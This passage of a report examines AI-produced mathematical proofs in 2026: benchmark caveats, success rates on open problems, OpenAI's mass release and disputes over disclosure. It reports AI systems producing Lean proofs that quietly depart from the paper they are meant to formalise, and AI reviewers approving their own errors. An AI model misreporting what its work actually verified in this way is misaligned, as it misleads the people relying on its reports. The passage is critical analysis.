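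Low scores on ProofBench can be misleading. DeepSeek V4 proved nearly everything it submitted but scored 16%, because it usually ran out of turns before submitting anything. A user could probably get better results than this score suggests by changing the harness.

Proofs described as "verified by Lean" can meet different standards. Vals AI accepts `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a goal by running compiled code and so relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. An earlier version of the grader rejected such proofs, but Vals AI reversed this because the models' instructions hadn't ruled them out. The change altered the results of seven models by one problem each. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis met a stricter requirement, since it used only the three standard axioms.

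A nearly perfect score on ProofBench is weak evidence of how well a system does research. The table compares three models' ProofBench scores with their results in First Proof's October round, where the systems wrote their proofs in prose.

| Model | ProofBench | First Proof, October |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 3 of 10, with the Siege skill |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99% | 7 of 10, called directly |
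| Kimi K3 | 87% | 0 of 10, in the Humanize harness |

The gap is widest for Kimi K3. The harness or the lack of a checker in First Proof could explain part of it. But ProofBench problems also have known solutions, many in textbooks that the models may have seen during training, and people had already stated the problems in Lean.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, both as a paper and as a Lean formalisation, that solutions to these equations can break down in finite time. The Irish Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026) reports that leading experts on fluids found the 166-page paper difficult to read. Many readers therefore had to rely on the Lean version. According to Scientific American, certification in Lean "all but guarantees" that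 the proof is correct.

In October, Bastounis and colleagues, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, showed that this guarantee doesn't extend to the paper being formalised. They first gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this gives −1, while the polynomial equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof, but it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so it didn't verify the original argument.

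An AI system that keeps revising its Lean code until it compiles can easily depart from the proof in the paper it is formalizing. The compiler checks whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the paper. If the paper's proof has a mistake, the system may have to find a different argument to finish its task.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared parts of OpenAI's paper with the Lean code and described two mismatches in detail. One is in Lemma 8.6, which bounds the solution of a simpler equation in terms of the function F that goes into it. The paper bounds the solution's derivatives up to order m using derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the code needs derivatives of F up to order m + 5, so it is weaker.

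The difference comes from an infinite sum over pairs of whole numbers k, which stand for the frequencies in F. Taking m derivatives of the solution multiplies each term by up to about |k|ᵐ, and solving the equation can multiply it by one more power of |k|. Using m + 4 derivatives of F divides the term by |k|ᵐ⁺⁴, which leaves |k|⁻³, small enough for the sum to be finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses |k|⁻⁴ instead, which requires another derivative of F. The paper's exponents are correct, so this mismatch looks harmless to me, but the Lean theorem doesn't verify the paper's stronger bound.

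The other mismatch is in the proof that a certain solution is unique, which compares two possible solutions inside a region. The paper bounds the pressure term in this comparison using only B, a measure of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also includes A, which measures how sharply that difference varies from place to place. The paper's inequality between A and B can't be used to remove A from the Lean bound, so the Lean result doesn't imply the one in the paper.

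The Lean proof also avoids a theorem about certain operators that the paper cites, using a simpler property of the operators and an extra derivative instead. Lean therefore never checked whether the paper used the cited theorem correctly, and incorrect use of citations was a common source of errors in First Proof. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because its bound holds at every time, while the paper's holds only at almost every time.

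These examples prove that the code doesn't faithfully translate the whole paper, but not that anything in the paper is false. Bastounis and colleagues say explicitly that they make no claim about that. The examples aren't evidence of how common such mismatches are, because the team looked for problems and published two detailed examples. GPT-6 Astra helped with the search and described each mismatch in just over three minutes, after the team had told it which passage looked suspicious. People had to read carefully to confirm them. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking.

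OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports the company's explanation that its models may have produced two different proofs. Hansen himself thinks that the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem. But if there are two proofs, Lean has checked only one of them, and the human-readable one still needs referees. OpenAI's code repository describes its contents as formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper, which could easily lead readers to think that the lemmas match as well.

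The study also claims, much more broadly, that no program can always determine whether a faithful translation exists. The argument uses definitions such as "the least n for which this equation has no solution". Before translating one, a program must determine whether such an n exists, and for some families of equations no algorithm can do this in every case. This worst-case result rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it doesn't show that translations of ordinary papers will usually be wrong, or that a program can't check most of them well.

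### Checked proofs that nobody understands

Mathematicians want a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they expect its ideas to help with other problems. Seventeen million lines of Lean code can settle whether the hypothesis is true without giving anyone those ideas. Alpöge acknowledges this difficulty in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which quotes him as saying that he presented a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it.

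In September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, initiated a declaration on AI in mathematics. It describes solving problems as a tool for reaching conceptual understanding and warns that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts could harm the development of new ideas. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, made a more practical criticism at a meeting at the Royal Society in October, saying that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

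Defenders of machine-checked proofs point out that some proofs are too long for anyone to read, so only a machine can check them. They add that machine checking saves referees from spending months on an argument that turns out to be wrong. Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest using formal verification to decide which proofs deserve human attention. They also report that even failed attempts helped the mathematicians they worked with, because an unfinished Lean proof shows exactly which claims remain open.

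Explanations can also come later, as Rubinstein's draft shows. Within hours of the release of OpenAI's Yang–Mills code, other groups began using AI agents to write readable accounts of it. Bastounis and colleagues object that translating Lean back into prose raises the same problem of fidelity, and they are right that an AI-written account could misdescribe the proof. But its readers already know that the theorem is true and can check any doubtful step against the code, so they are better off than readers who have only an unchecked paper. A good test of such an account is whether mathematicians can use its ideas to prove something else. It is too early to tell for the Riemann Hypothesis.

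## Counting successes on open problems

The Lean check of the Riemann Hypothesis confirmed one theorem, but it doesn't show how many other famous problems Claude has tried and failed to solve. To estimate how often a system succeeds on open problems, a reader needs to know how many it tried, who chose them, how many runs each got and what happened to the failures.

Suppose one company gives its model 1,000 open problems, and the model has a 1% chance of solving each one. Another company gives its model 20 equally hard problems, and that model has a 50% chance of solving each one. Both companies can expect about ten correct proofs. If they publish only the proofs, their models look equally good, although the second is 50 times as likely to solve any given problem.

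Extra runs can also hide a low success rate, because a company can truthfully report that its model solved a problem even if a mathematician who ran the model on it once would almost certainly get no solution.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents what it calls a selection of ten results on long-standing open problems. It followed a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture that the company shared in May 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that people used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. Willison (2026), a software developer, puts the claimed cost of each result at less than $2,000 and points out that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them. If every attempt cost $2,000, each solution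 would cost $20,000 if the model solved one problem in ten, and $200,000 if it solved one in a hundred.

Counts can also include problems that are listed as "open" but were already solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published proofs that Bloom had missed, which was useful, but none of the ten problems was newly solved.

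### Three attempts on the Erdős problems

The Aletheia project shows how much the success rate depends on what counts as a success. Feng and colleagues ran the system on about 700 Erdős problems, and experts graded 200 of its candidate answers. They found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally wrong. Another 50 (25%) were technically correct but answered a misreading of the question. Only 13 (6.5%) answered the question Erdős meant to ask, and most of those problems already had solutions in the literature. The team counts four as new solutions found autonomously.

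In a single run on the 700 problems, Aletheia's success rate was 9% if every technically correct answer counts, 1.9% if the answer must address the intended question, and 0.6% if it must also be new and produced autonomously.

The success rate also depends on the budget. Of the 68 problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%) under the fixed budget, while all attempts together solved five (7%). The 3% figure is the better guide for a user with a similar budget. The 7% figure shows that AI can solve more of the problems, but it can only rise as people keep trying.

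Two successes are too few to estimate Astra's success rate precisely. If the 68 problems were a random sample from a larger pool, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.4% to 10%. AlphaProof Nexus produced formal proofs for nine of 353 Erdős problems, a rate of 2.5%, which is well within that range. The systems tried different problems under different conditions, so this doesn't mean that they are equally good.

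### A random sample of conjectures

People have worked on the famous Erdős problems for decades. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) instead tested models on conjectures that mathematicians had recently stated in ordinary papers. Their collection contained 3,738 conjectures in June 2026. After two rounds of filtering by language models, 1,924 appeared to be real and still open. The team then chose 200 papers at random and one conjecture from each, so that papers with many conjectures would not dominate the sample.

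A model could return a proof, a counterexample or a statement that the conjecture remained unresolved. Under its instructions, a flawed proof was far worse than an honest "unresolved". Each unresolved conjecture went to the next model, along with the earlier attempts.

| Model | Conjectures tried | Proofs proposed | Counterexamples proposed | Median cost per conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search | 200 | 33 | 49 | $0.97 |
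| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, without search | 118 | 11 | 15 | $0.41 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro, without search | 92 | 11 | 6 | $1.71 |

The models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures, or 62.5%. If the median costs are typical, the whole experiment cost about $400. Astra Pro attempted only the conjectures that the other two models had failed to resolve, so its lower rate doesn't show that it was the weaker model.

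The 62.5% is the share of problems with a claimed solution, and no expert checked the answers. New instances of the same models reviewed them and accepted 84%, or about 105. A model may approve its own mistakes, as the Nemotron tests showed, so the number of correct answers could be well below 105. Jenne and colleagues warn that their figures are not rates of newly solved problems.

Many of the correct answers may also be uninteresting. An AI reviewer classified about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two models as "off-the-shelf", meaning a specialist would have them on a standard list of things to try. One proposed counterexample to a number theory conjecture was the trivial group, which has just one element. Another was a graph with a single vertex, which the model itself called a "literal counterexample". The mathematicians who posed these conjectures had probably left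 out a condition that seemed obvious to them. The models had instructions to interpret each conjecture as intended, but this evidently didn't prevent such answers.

Suppose an author conjectures that every network of a certain kind contains a loop. A network with one point and no connections refutes the statement, but the author only has to add "with at least three points" to rule it out. Such a counterexample can help the author correct the paper, but counting it as a solved open problem would be misleading.

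Later papers or revisions had already settled nine of the conjectures for which the models offered proofs, despite two rounds of filtering meant to remove such cases. In three of the nine, the model also gave its own argument.

The harder cases looked more promising. The AI reviewer rated five of Astra Pro's six counterexamples as nontrivial modifications of known ones. Seven of Astra Pro's 11 proofs built on earlier attempts, so those attempts had sometimes made real progress. But long, detailed attempts were no more likely than short ones to lead to a solution in the next pass, and according to one of Astra Pro's answers, the main inequality in an earlier attempt was false.

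The conjectures are probably also easier on average than the Erdős problems. Mathematicians often put a conjecture in a paper without seriously trying to prove it, or because they expect progress soon. This difference in difficulty and the inclusion of unchecked claims in one figure could together explain much of the gap between 62.5% here and 3% in Epoch AI's set.

### How far expert checking reaches

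A system called FAR finds open problems itself by searching papers in a field that people choose. It then tries to solve them and checks the results. In a combinatorics trial described in Techno-Science's *This AI combs through thousands of articles*, FAR attempted 4,717 problems and produced 1,050 answers that it presented as new. Other AI agents accepted 598 of these, and a final selection reduced them to 77.

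The researchers checked 15 of the 77. All 15 were mathematically correct, though one result had appeared elsewhere a few months earlier. That leaves 14 confirmed new results, or 0.3% of the problems tried. The true rate is almost certainly higher, because nobody checked the other 583 accepted answers. But the 15 were results the researchers found particularly interesting, so the unchecked answers may be correct less often.

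Full counts also help readers see what a system achieved. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, started with 1,094 small abstract computers for which nobody had proved whether they stop or run forever. Their Gemini-based system picked out 50 candidates. For 11 machines with no earlier analysis, it proved in Lean that the question of whether the machine stops is equivalent to a simpler question in arithmetic. It found similar results for another 14 that people had already studied. These results do not settle whether any of the machines stops, and the team does not claim that they do.

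### The October release in numbers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families, by far the largest collection of AI-written proofs to date. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can include a main result, its consequences, supporting arguments and alternative proofs. The average family has about two manuscripts, so 722 is not the number of problems solved.

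NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'* gives the number of problems as 377 rather than 372. The reason is unclear, but the extra five may come from families that address more than one problem or from a later count. The figure of 372 is safer because it matches OpenAI's own grouping.

The model had tried about 4,000 problems. The table estimates how many reached each stage, using percentages from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

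| Stage | Approximate number | Share of problems tried |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 4,000 | 100% |
| Families published | 372 | 9.3% |
| Problems fully solved, according to OpenAI | 234 | 5.9% |
| Main results with a Lean proof | 156 | 3.9% |

Another 27% of the families have claimed results only for special cases. The 9.3% rate is impressive for problems that specialists had left open, and publishing the number tried was a clear improvement on the August announcement. Leech and colleagues note that 9.3% is much lower than the 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. A company could truthfully quote either rate by choosing which set of problems to mention.

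Even 9.3% is hard to interpret. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved more problems than the release shows. OpenAI also hasn't published the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell how hard the full set was.

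It is unclear who chose the problems. Some were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suggested that the model had proposed them itself. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If the model did propose the problems, it might have favoured ones it could probably solve.

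OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, which would make the proofs one-shot. The exceptions include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture and a paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which people also edited to make it easier to read. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly put at $100 to $1,000. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who later examined the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as saying that claims of one-shot, single-agent proofs should count as "unverified" until others can use the model to replicate them. He is right that outsiders can't check the number of runs, but this doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct.

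### Errors found so far

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the error invalidated the main argument of one paper and a construction used in two others. The company also revised 14 manuscripts to repair proofs, correct claims and clarify assumptions. Infobae still reported three withdrawals at the end of November.

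Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found it in an internal audit. OpenAI acted quickly and kept the earlier versions public.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but the error rate could be higher or lower, because some of the revisions were minor and readers can't report mistakes in papers they haven't read. A company representative said that about half the results came out without full verification. If 5% of the roughly 216 main results without a Lean proof are wrong, about 11 are false, and many of those could go unnoticed for a long time.

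Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors that may be serious. Kevin Buzzard, the Lean expert, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field of number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one of those had a Lean proof. Other readers could barely follow the papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop. But Hector Pasten of the Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he saw cited other people's work better than earlier AI papers had.

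Errors can spread because some of the results depend on one another. One paper claims that no algorithm can decide whether any given equation of a certain kind has a solution in fractions, a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. Its proof relies on two other new results in the release, and neither had independent confirmation when Leech and colleagues wrote about them. If each of the three papers has a 95% chance of being correct on its own, and their errors are independent, the full proof has an 86% chance of being valid.

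A Lean proof removes much of this doubt, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. In the days after the release, Leech and colleagues found no general confirmation of such matches. They were more confident about the paper claiming that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its Lean statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's standard definition of the function, and another person replicated the check.

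The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November independently establishes this part of the paper, because it shows that all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2. The paper makes the same claim about a larger family, Dirichlet L-functions, which the ordinary Riemann Hypothesis doesn't cover, so that claim still needs its own proof.

### Attempts, claims and confirmations compared

The projects define success differently, so the table gives claimed and confirmed solutions separately. "Unknown" means that this report has no established figure for the cost.

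| Project | Problems tried | Solutions claimed | Solutions confirmed | Cost | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, Erdős problems | About 700 | 200 candidates graded | 13 meaningful, including 4 new and autonomous | Unknown | Experts graded the answers and searched for earlier solutions |
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 9, in Lean | A few hundred dollars per solved problem | People supplied the formal statements |
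| Epoch AI's Erdős set | 68 | 2 by Astra under the fixed budget | 2, or 5 across all attempts | Fixed budget for the first figure | Epoch AI chose the set and the budget |
| Jenne and colleagues, random conjectures | 200 | 125 | None by experts; about 105 passed AI review | Median of $0.41 to $1.71 per attempt | People designed the sampling and prompts |
| FAR, combinatorics | 4,717 | 1,050 | 14 new results among 15 checked | Unknown | People chose the field and checked 15 results |
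| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 372 families, some only partial | About 156 main results have Lean proofs | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | The company selected the results to publish |

Claimed answers covered between 3% and 63% of the problems, including 29% for Aletheia's candidates. The confirmed rates are much closer together, ranging from 0.3% for FAR to 4% for OpenAI, or 7% if every attempt on Epoch AI's set counts. This range excludes the random conjectures, which no expert checked. Some of these rates are low because people have checked few of the answers, so they don't show how much the systems can prove. A report that AI solves most open problems may be based on claimed answers rather than confirmed ones.

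### Navier–Stokes

OpenAI individually chose the problems behind its most famous results, so an overall success rate is a poor guide to those results. How far each result counts as unaided depends on what people did before, during and after the run.

Mathematicians had been getting closer to solving the Navier–Stokes problem before OpenAI announced its solution on 8 September. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Martin Hairer says that everyone expected this to be the next Millennium Prize problem to be solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were working on it using Codex and Claude. OpenAI began training its new model only on 28 August, according to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

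Dos Santos and colleagues describe OpenAI's system as multi-agent, and Leech and colleagues refer to swarms of 10,000 agents. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, Buckmaster and Alpöge allege that the company spent about $15 million on computing. If so, this one result cost at least 15,000 times as much as a typical October result, using the top of Leech and colleagues' range. The $15 million figure warrants caution because it comes from critics of the company.

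Buckmaster and Alpöge also allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. The dispute affects whether the proof counts as autonomous as well as who deserves credit, because a run that started from their unpublished approach would have had human mathematical input even if nobody gave the model hints along the way. To settle the question, outsiders would need more than the published proof. They would need the prompts, the logs and a record of what data the model had seen.

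After the run, OpenAI published the paper and its Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues showed that the Lean proof doesn't verify every argument in the paper. Experts generally believe the result but have learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the paper "is not written for humans" and needs serious rewriting.

### Local smoothing and Kakeya

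On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves even out over time. The company says this result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is that a set containing a thin needle in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even though its volume can be zero.

Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had already proved the three-dimensional case in 2025, work that helped Wang win a Fields Medal. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* points out that OpenAI's 6 October release already contained claimed proofs of the four-dimensional case and of a stronger three-dimensional version. The later announcement therefore extended claims only a few weeks old, which mathematicians had barely begun to examine.

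OpenAI attributes the proof to an internal model. It followed outside experts' advice to publish the proof directly on GitHub without appointing a group to oversee it. SMARTmania reported that independent checking of all three October results was only just beginning. The local smoothing result is therefore best treated as a serious claim that anyone can now examine.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

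The second result of 26 October would overturn an assumption behind hundreds of papers in computer science, the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT problems, where the task is to decide whether n variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the number of steps.

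OpenAI says that its model found a subexponential-time algorithm for 3-SAT that also counts all the solutions. This would refute the exponential time hypothesis, but it would not make 3-SAT easy. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps would be enough to refute the hypothesis, yet with 10,000 variables it would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. The result leaves open whether P equals NP, the best-known question in the field.

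OpenAI published both the written argument and a Lean proof, so anyone can check them. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, are examining the result with Ryan Williams of MIT. They stressed in an open letter that their involvement does not certify it. Williams said they had signed no confidentiality agreement and would receive no payment.

### Yang–Mills existence

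The third result is the existence proof for Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. According to OpenAI's timeline, quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the models produced a prose proof on 9 September and a proof for a related theory of quarks on 18 September. OpenAI finished the Lean version of the first proof on 16 October and announced the results ten days later.

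The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, said in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten people like Balaban would probably have finished the work by the 1990s. This suggests the model's main achievement was carrying out a known but extremely complicated programme. That is still remarkable, because no person had managed it in about 40 years.

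After the run, OpenAI gave the material to five physicists led by the Nobel laureate David Gross. On 10 November, they said they were satisfied, having checked that the Lean formalisation, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. They published the formalisation but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page prose proof, which was still unreleased when Mint reported their verdict.

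The committee's approval is therefore good evidence about what the formal statement means, but not an endorsement of the prose argument. The proof also doesn't settle the whole Millennium Prize problem, because it leaves out the mass gap, the claim that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* adds that the accompanying paper doesn't prove that the theory's limit in infinite space is unique. Witten thinks the result is a very important milestone but guesses a proof of the mass gap is a long way off.

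### Disclosure and selective access

The Fields medallists who initiated the September declaration also objected that AI companies often rush out solutions without time for a proper write-up or citations. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes their warning that this "raises severe attribution and plagiarism questions". OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an advisory board. The mathematicians instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI).

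AGMAI's nine members include Hairer, Witten, Timothy Gowers and Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organisers of First Proof. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says that the group receives no money from AI companies and can speak freely in public, apart from confidentiality requirements. The group can only give advice, and OpenAI made clear that this would not include advice on how fast to pursue new results.

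AGMAI received more than 600 replies when it asked mathematicians what responsible publication would mean. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens with a request that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. AGMAI made this request because it fears a two-tier system in which the companies advance faster than everyone else, according to The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*. The rest of the advice covers what companies should do if they continue anyway. OpenAI published its October results a week later and followed only part of the advice.

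| Advice | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Published results from an unreleased model |
| Release results promptly through academic channels | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| Name the model | Did not name it |
| Publish the prompts | Published them for ten results |
| Publish the computing costs | Gave an average, but not the time for each problem |

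OpenAI said that it had drawn on the group's advice, and according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, it promises better citations, exposition and presentation in future. It also plans to fund workshops on the results. OpenAI did publish the number of problems tried and a protocol for corrections, so the blog post *Slopocalypse* goes too far in arguing that the company simply ignored the recommendations. But OpenAI did not follow the request that AGMAI put first. AGMAI declined to give a verdict itself, leaving that to the mathematical community.

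Other mathematicians do not want to take part in the process. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Its members already pledge not to work with commercial AI companies. A boycott would let them avoid giving these companies free labour or prestige, but it would also leave fewer independent experts to find errors in papers that are already public.

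Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, suggested a more modest change, announcing only the results with Lean proofs at first. This would have cut the release by more than half and given readers a better place to start. But important unformalised results would have stayed secret for longer, and AGMAI had asked for prompt release.

More broadly, Buckmaster told CNBC he worries that reviewers of grant proposals may use language models to summarise them, which could expose unpublished ideas to AI companies. He raised this as a possibility and did not claim that a company had used anyone's proposal. Still, the possibility makes autonomy harder to establish for open problems than for the First Proof questions, whose authors took precautions to keep their solutions away from the models.

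The day before the announcements of 26 October, AGMAI advised companies against choosing in advance which mathematicians will receive and present their results. It warned that this leads to unequal access, borrowed reputation and biased selection. It recommended that companies put results in repositories they don't control, provide formal proofs and disclose how they select problems.

OpenAI admits that using selected groups may create problems, but it also lets experts catch mistakes and explain a difficult proof before many readers try to understand it. The group examining the Exponential Time Hypothesis offers these advantages without withholding anything from others. The Yang–Mills committee kept the proof to itself because it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct and planned to write its own account.

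That was a reasonable argument for a short delay, but it became much weaker once the committee was satisfied and the Lean code was public. Mathematicians have complained that such secrecy makes needless errors more likely, Hindustan Times reports. Without the prose proof, outsiders can check the theorem, but they can't easily learn its methods or see whether the proof gives Balaban and others proper credit. Soon after the announcement, AGMAI had called for the immediate release of the details.

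Publishing failures would be easier than resolving any of these disputes. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to release the problems its model could not solve, which would let others judge how hard the set was and try it with different systems. For its next run, OpenAI could also publish an encrypted list of problems beforehand and decrypt it afterwards, much as First Proof did with its answers in February. This would prevent the company from leaving failures out of the count.

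## Deciding whether proof results carry over to other work

When OpenAI (2026) announced its disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May, it argued that a model able to keep a complicated argument coherent and produce work that survives expert scrutiny should also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. It said that people would still choose the problems and interpret the results, and it did not claim that such a model could work unsupervised in those fields.

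That conclusion holds only if the system's skill carries over, along with the conditions that keep its mistakes from doing harm. A system could be just as skilled in a new field and still cause damage if nothing there stops a bad answer before it takes effect.

### What makes proof easy to leave unsupervised

Five features of proof make it unusually safe to leave to a machine:

- The task is fully stated. A solver doesn't need to know who is asking or why.
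- Correctness doesn't depend on the world. No measurement or change in the law can make a valid proof invalid.
- A wrong attempt harms nobody, as long as the system only writes text.
- Retries are cheap. In October, GPT-6 Astra attempted all ten First Proof problems for $36.
- People or programs can check a finished answer before anyone uses it.

Even proof only partly has these features. Aletheia misread the Erdős problems, which shows that a task may not be fully stated, and experts can take months to check a proof. But other kinds of work completely lack several of these features.

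| Feature | Software with tests | Empirical science | Medical or legal advice | Actions on live systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully stated task | Partly | Partly | Rarely | Partly |
| Correctness independent of the world | Until people use it | No | No | No |
| Harmless wrong attempts | In a sandbox | Often | Only if nobody follows the advice | No |
| Cheap retries | Yes | Only for analysis and simulation | Only for drafts | Often not |
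| Check before use | Partly | By repeating the work | By a professional | Only if the action can wait |

Software development is the work most like theorem proving, because a system can work on a copy of the code, run the tests and start again if they fail. But the tests cover only part of the task. A program that sorts names could pass every test on English names and still put "Ørsted" in the wrong place. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki says in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* that progress is easier to judge in mathematics than in most programming, where quality depends on good abstractions and on handling unusual cases. According to MIT Sloan, reviewers also struggle to keep up with the amount of code AI produces, and the code often ships anyway.

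In empirical science, a hypothesis can be logical and still false, so someone has to test it by experiment. If each experiment takes six weeks, twenty in a row take more than two years. Repeating an experiment is often the only thorough way to check its result, and it takes about as much work as the original. A failed experiment usually wastes only time and materials, but one that involves patients or dangerous substances can hurt people.

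People who ask for medical or legal advice often leave out something important. A patient might ask about a headache without mentioning that she takes blood thinners. An AI system can redraft its advice many times, but the patient can't undo taking the wrong drug, and a client who misses a filing deadline may lose his case. The outcome is also a poor guide to whether the advice was right. If 70% of patients recover without treatment, one recovery is weak evidence that the treatment worked.

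On a live computer system, actions take effect immediately, and even a retry can do harm. If an AI agent pays a supplier but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the agent may try again and pay twice. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching the same identifying key to both requests, so that the bank ignores the second. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a language model writes the request afresh each time, so the second may differ from the first and a key based on the original wording may not match.

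### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose a task has 20 steps, each depending on the ones before it, and a system gets each step right 90% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance that all 20 steps are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

Suppose a checker catches 80% of the errors and the system repairs every error caught. An error then gets through a given step with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the chance of a fully correct run rises to 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

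| Share of errors caught and repaired | All 20 steps correct | All 100 steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | Under 0.01% |
| 50% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 67% | 13% |
| 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% |

These figures assume that the checker never flags a correct step. They also depend on how often repairs are correct. If only 90% are correct and nobody checks them, the 67% falls to 57%.

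In theorem proving, a system can also write many drafts and use a reliable checker to pick a correct one. If each run has a 12% chance of success, at least one of 20 independent runs will succeed about 92% of the time, but the chance stays at 12% if the task allows only one attempt. A high score from a harness that writes many drafts of each proof is therefore poor evidence of how the model would do on a task it can attempt only once.

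AI systems can complete very long tasks if the steps are simple enough. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a task into tiny steps and corrects errors as it goes. The main condition is that, at each step, the model is likely to give the right answer and no wrong answer is more likely. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over nine answers is right more than 99.9% of the time, and the chance of getting 20 steps right rises to 98%. But if the model usually makes the same mistake on some step, voting makes that mistake more likely to be chosen. The hard steps in First Proof's problems were often like this, since no one knew how to divide them into easy pieces.

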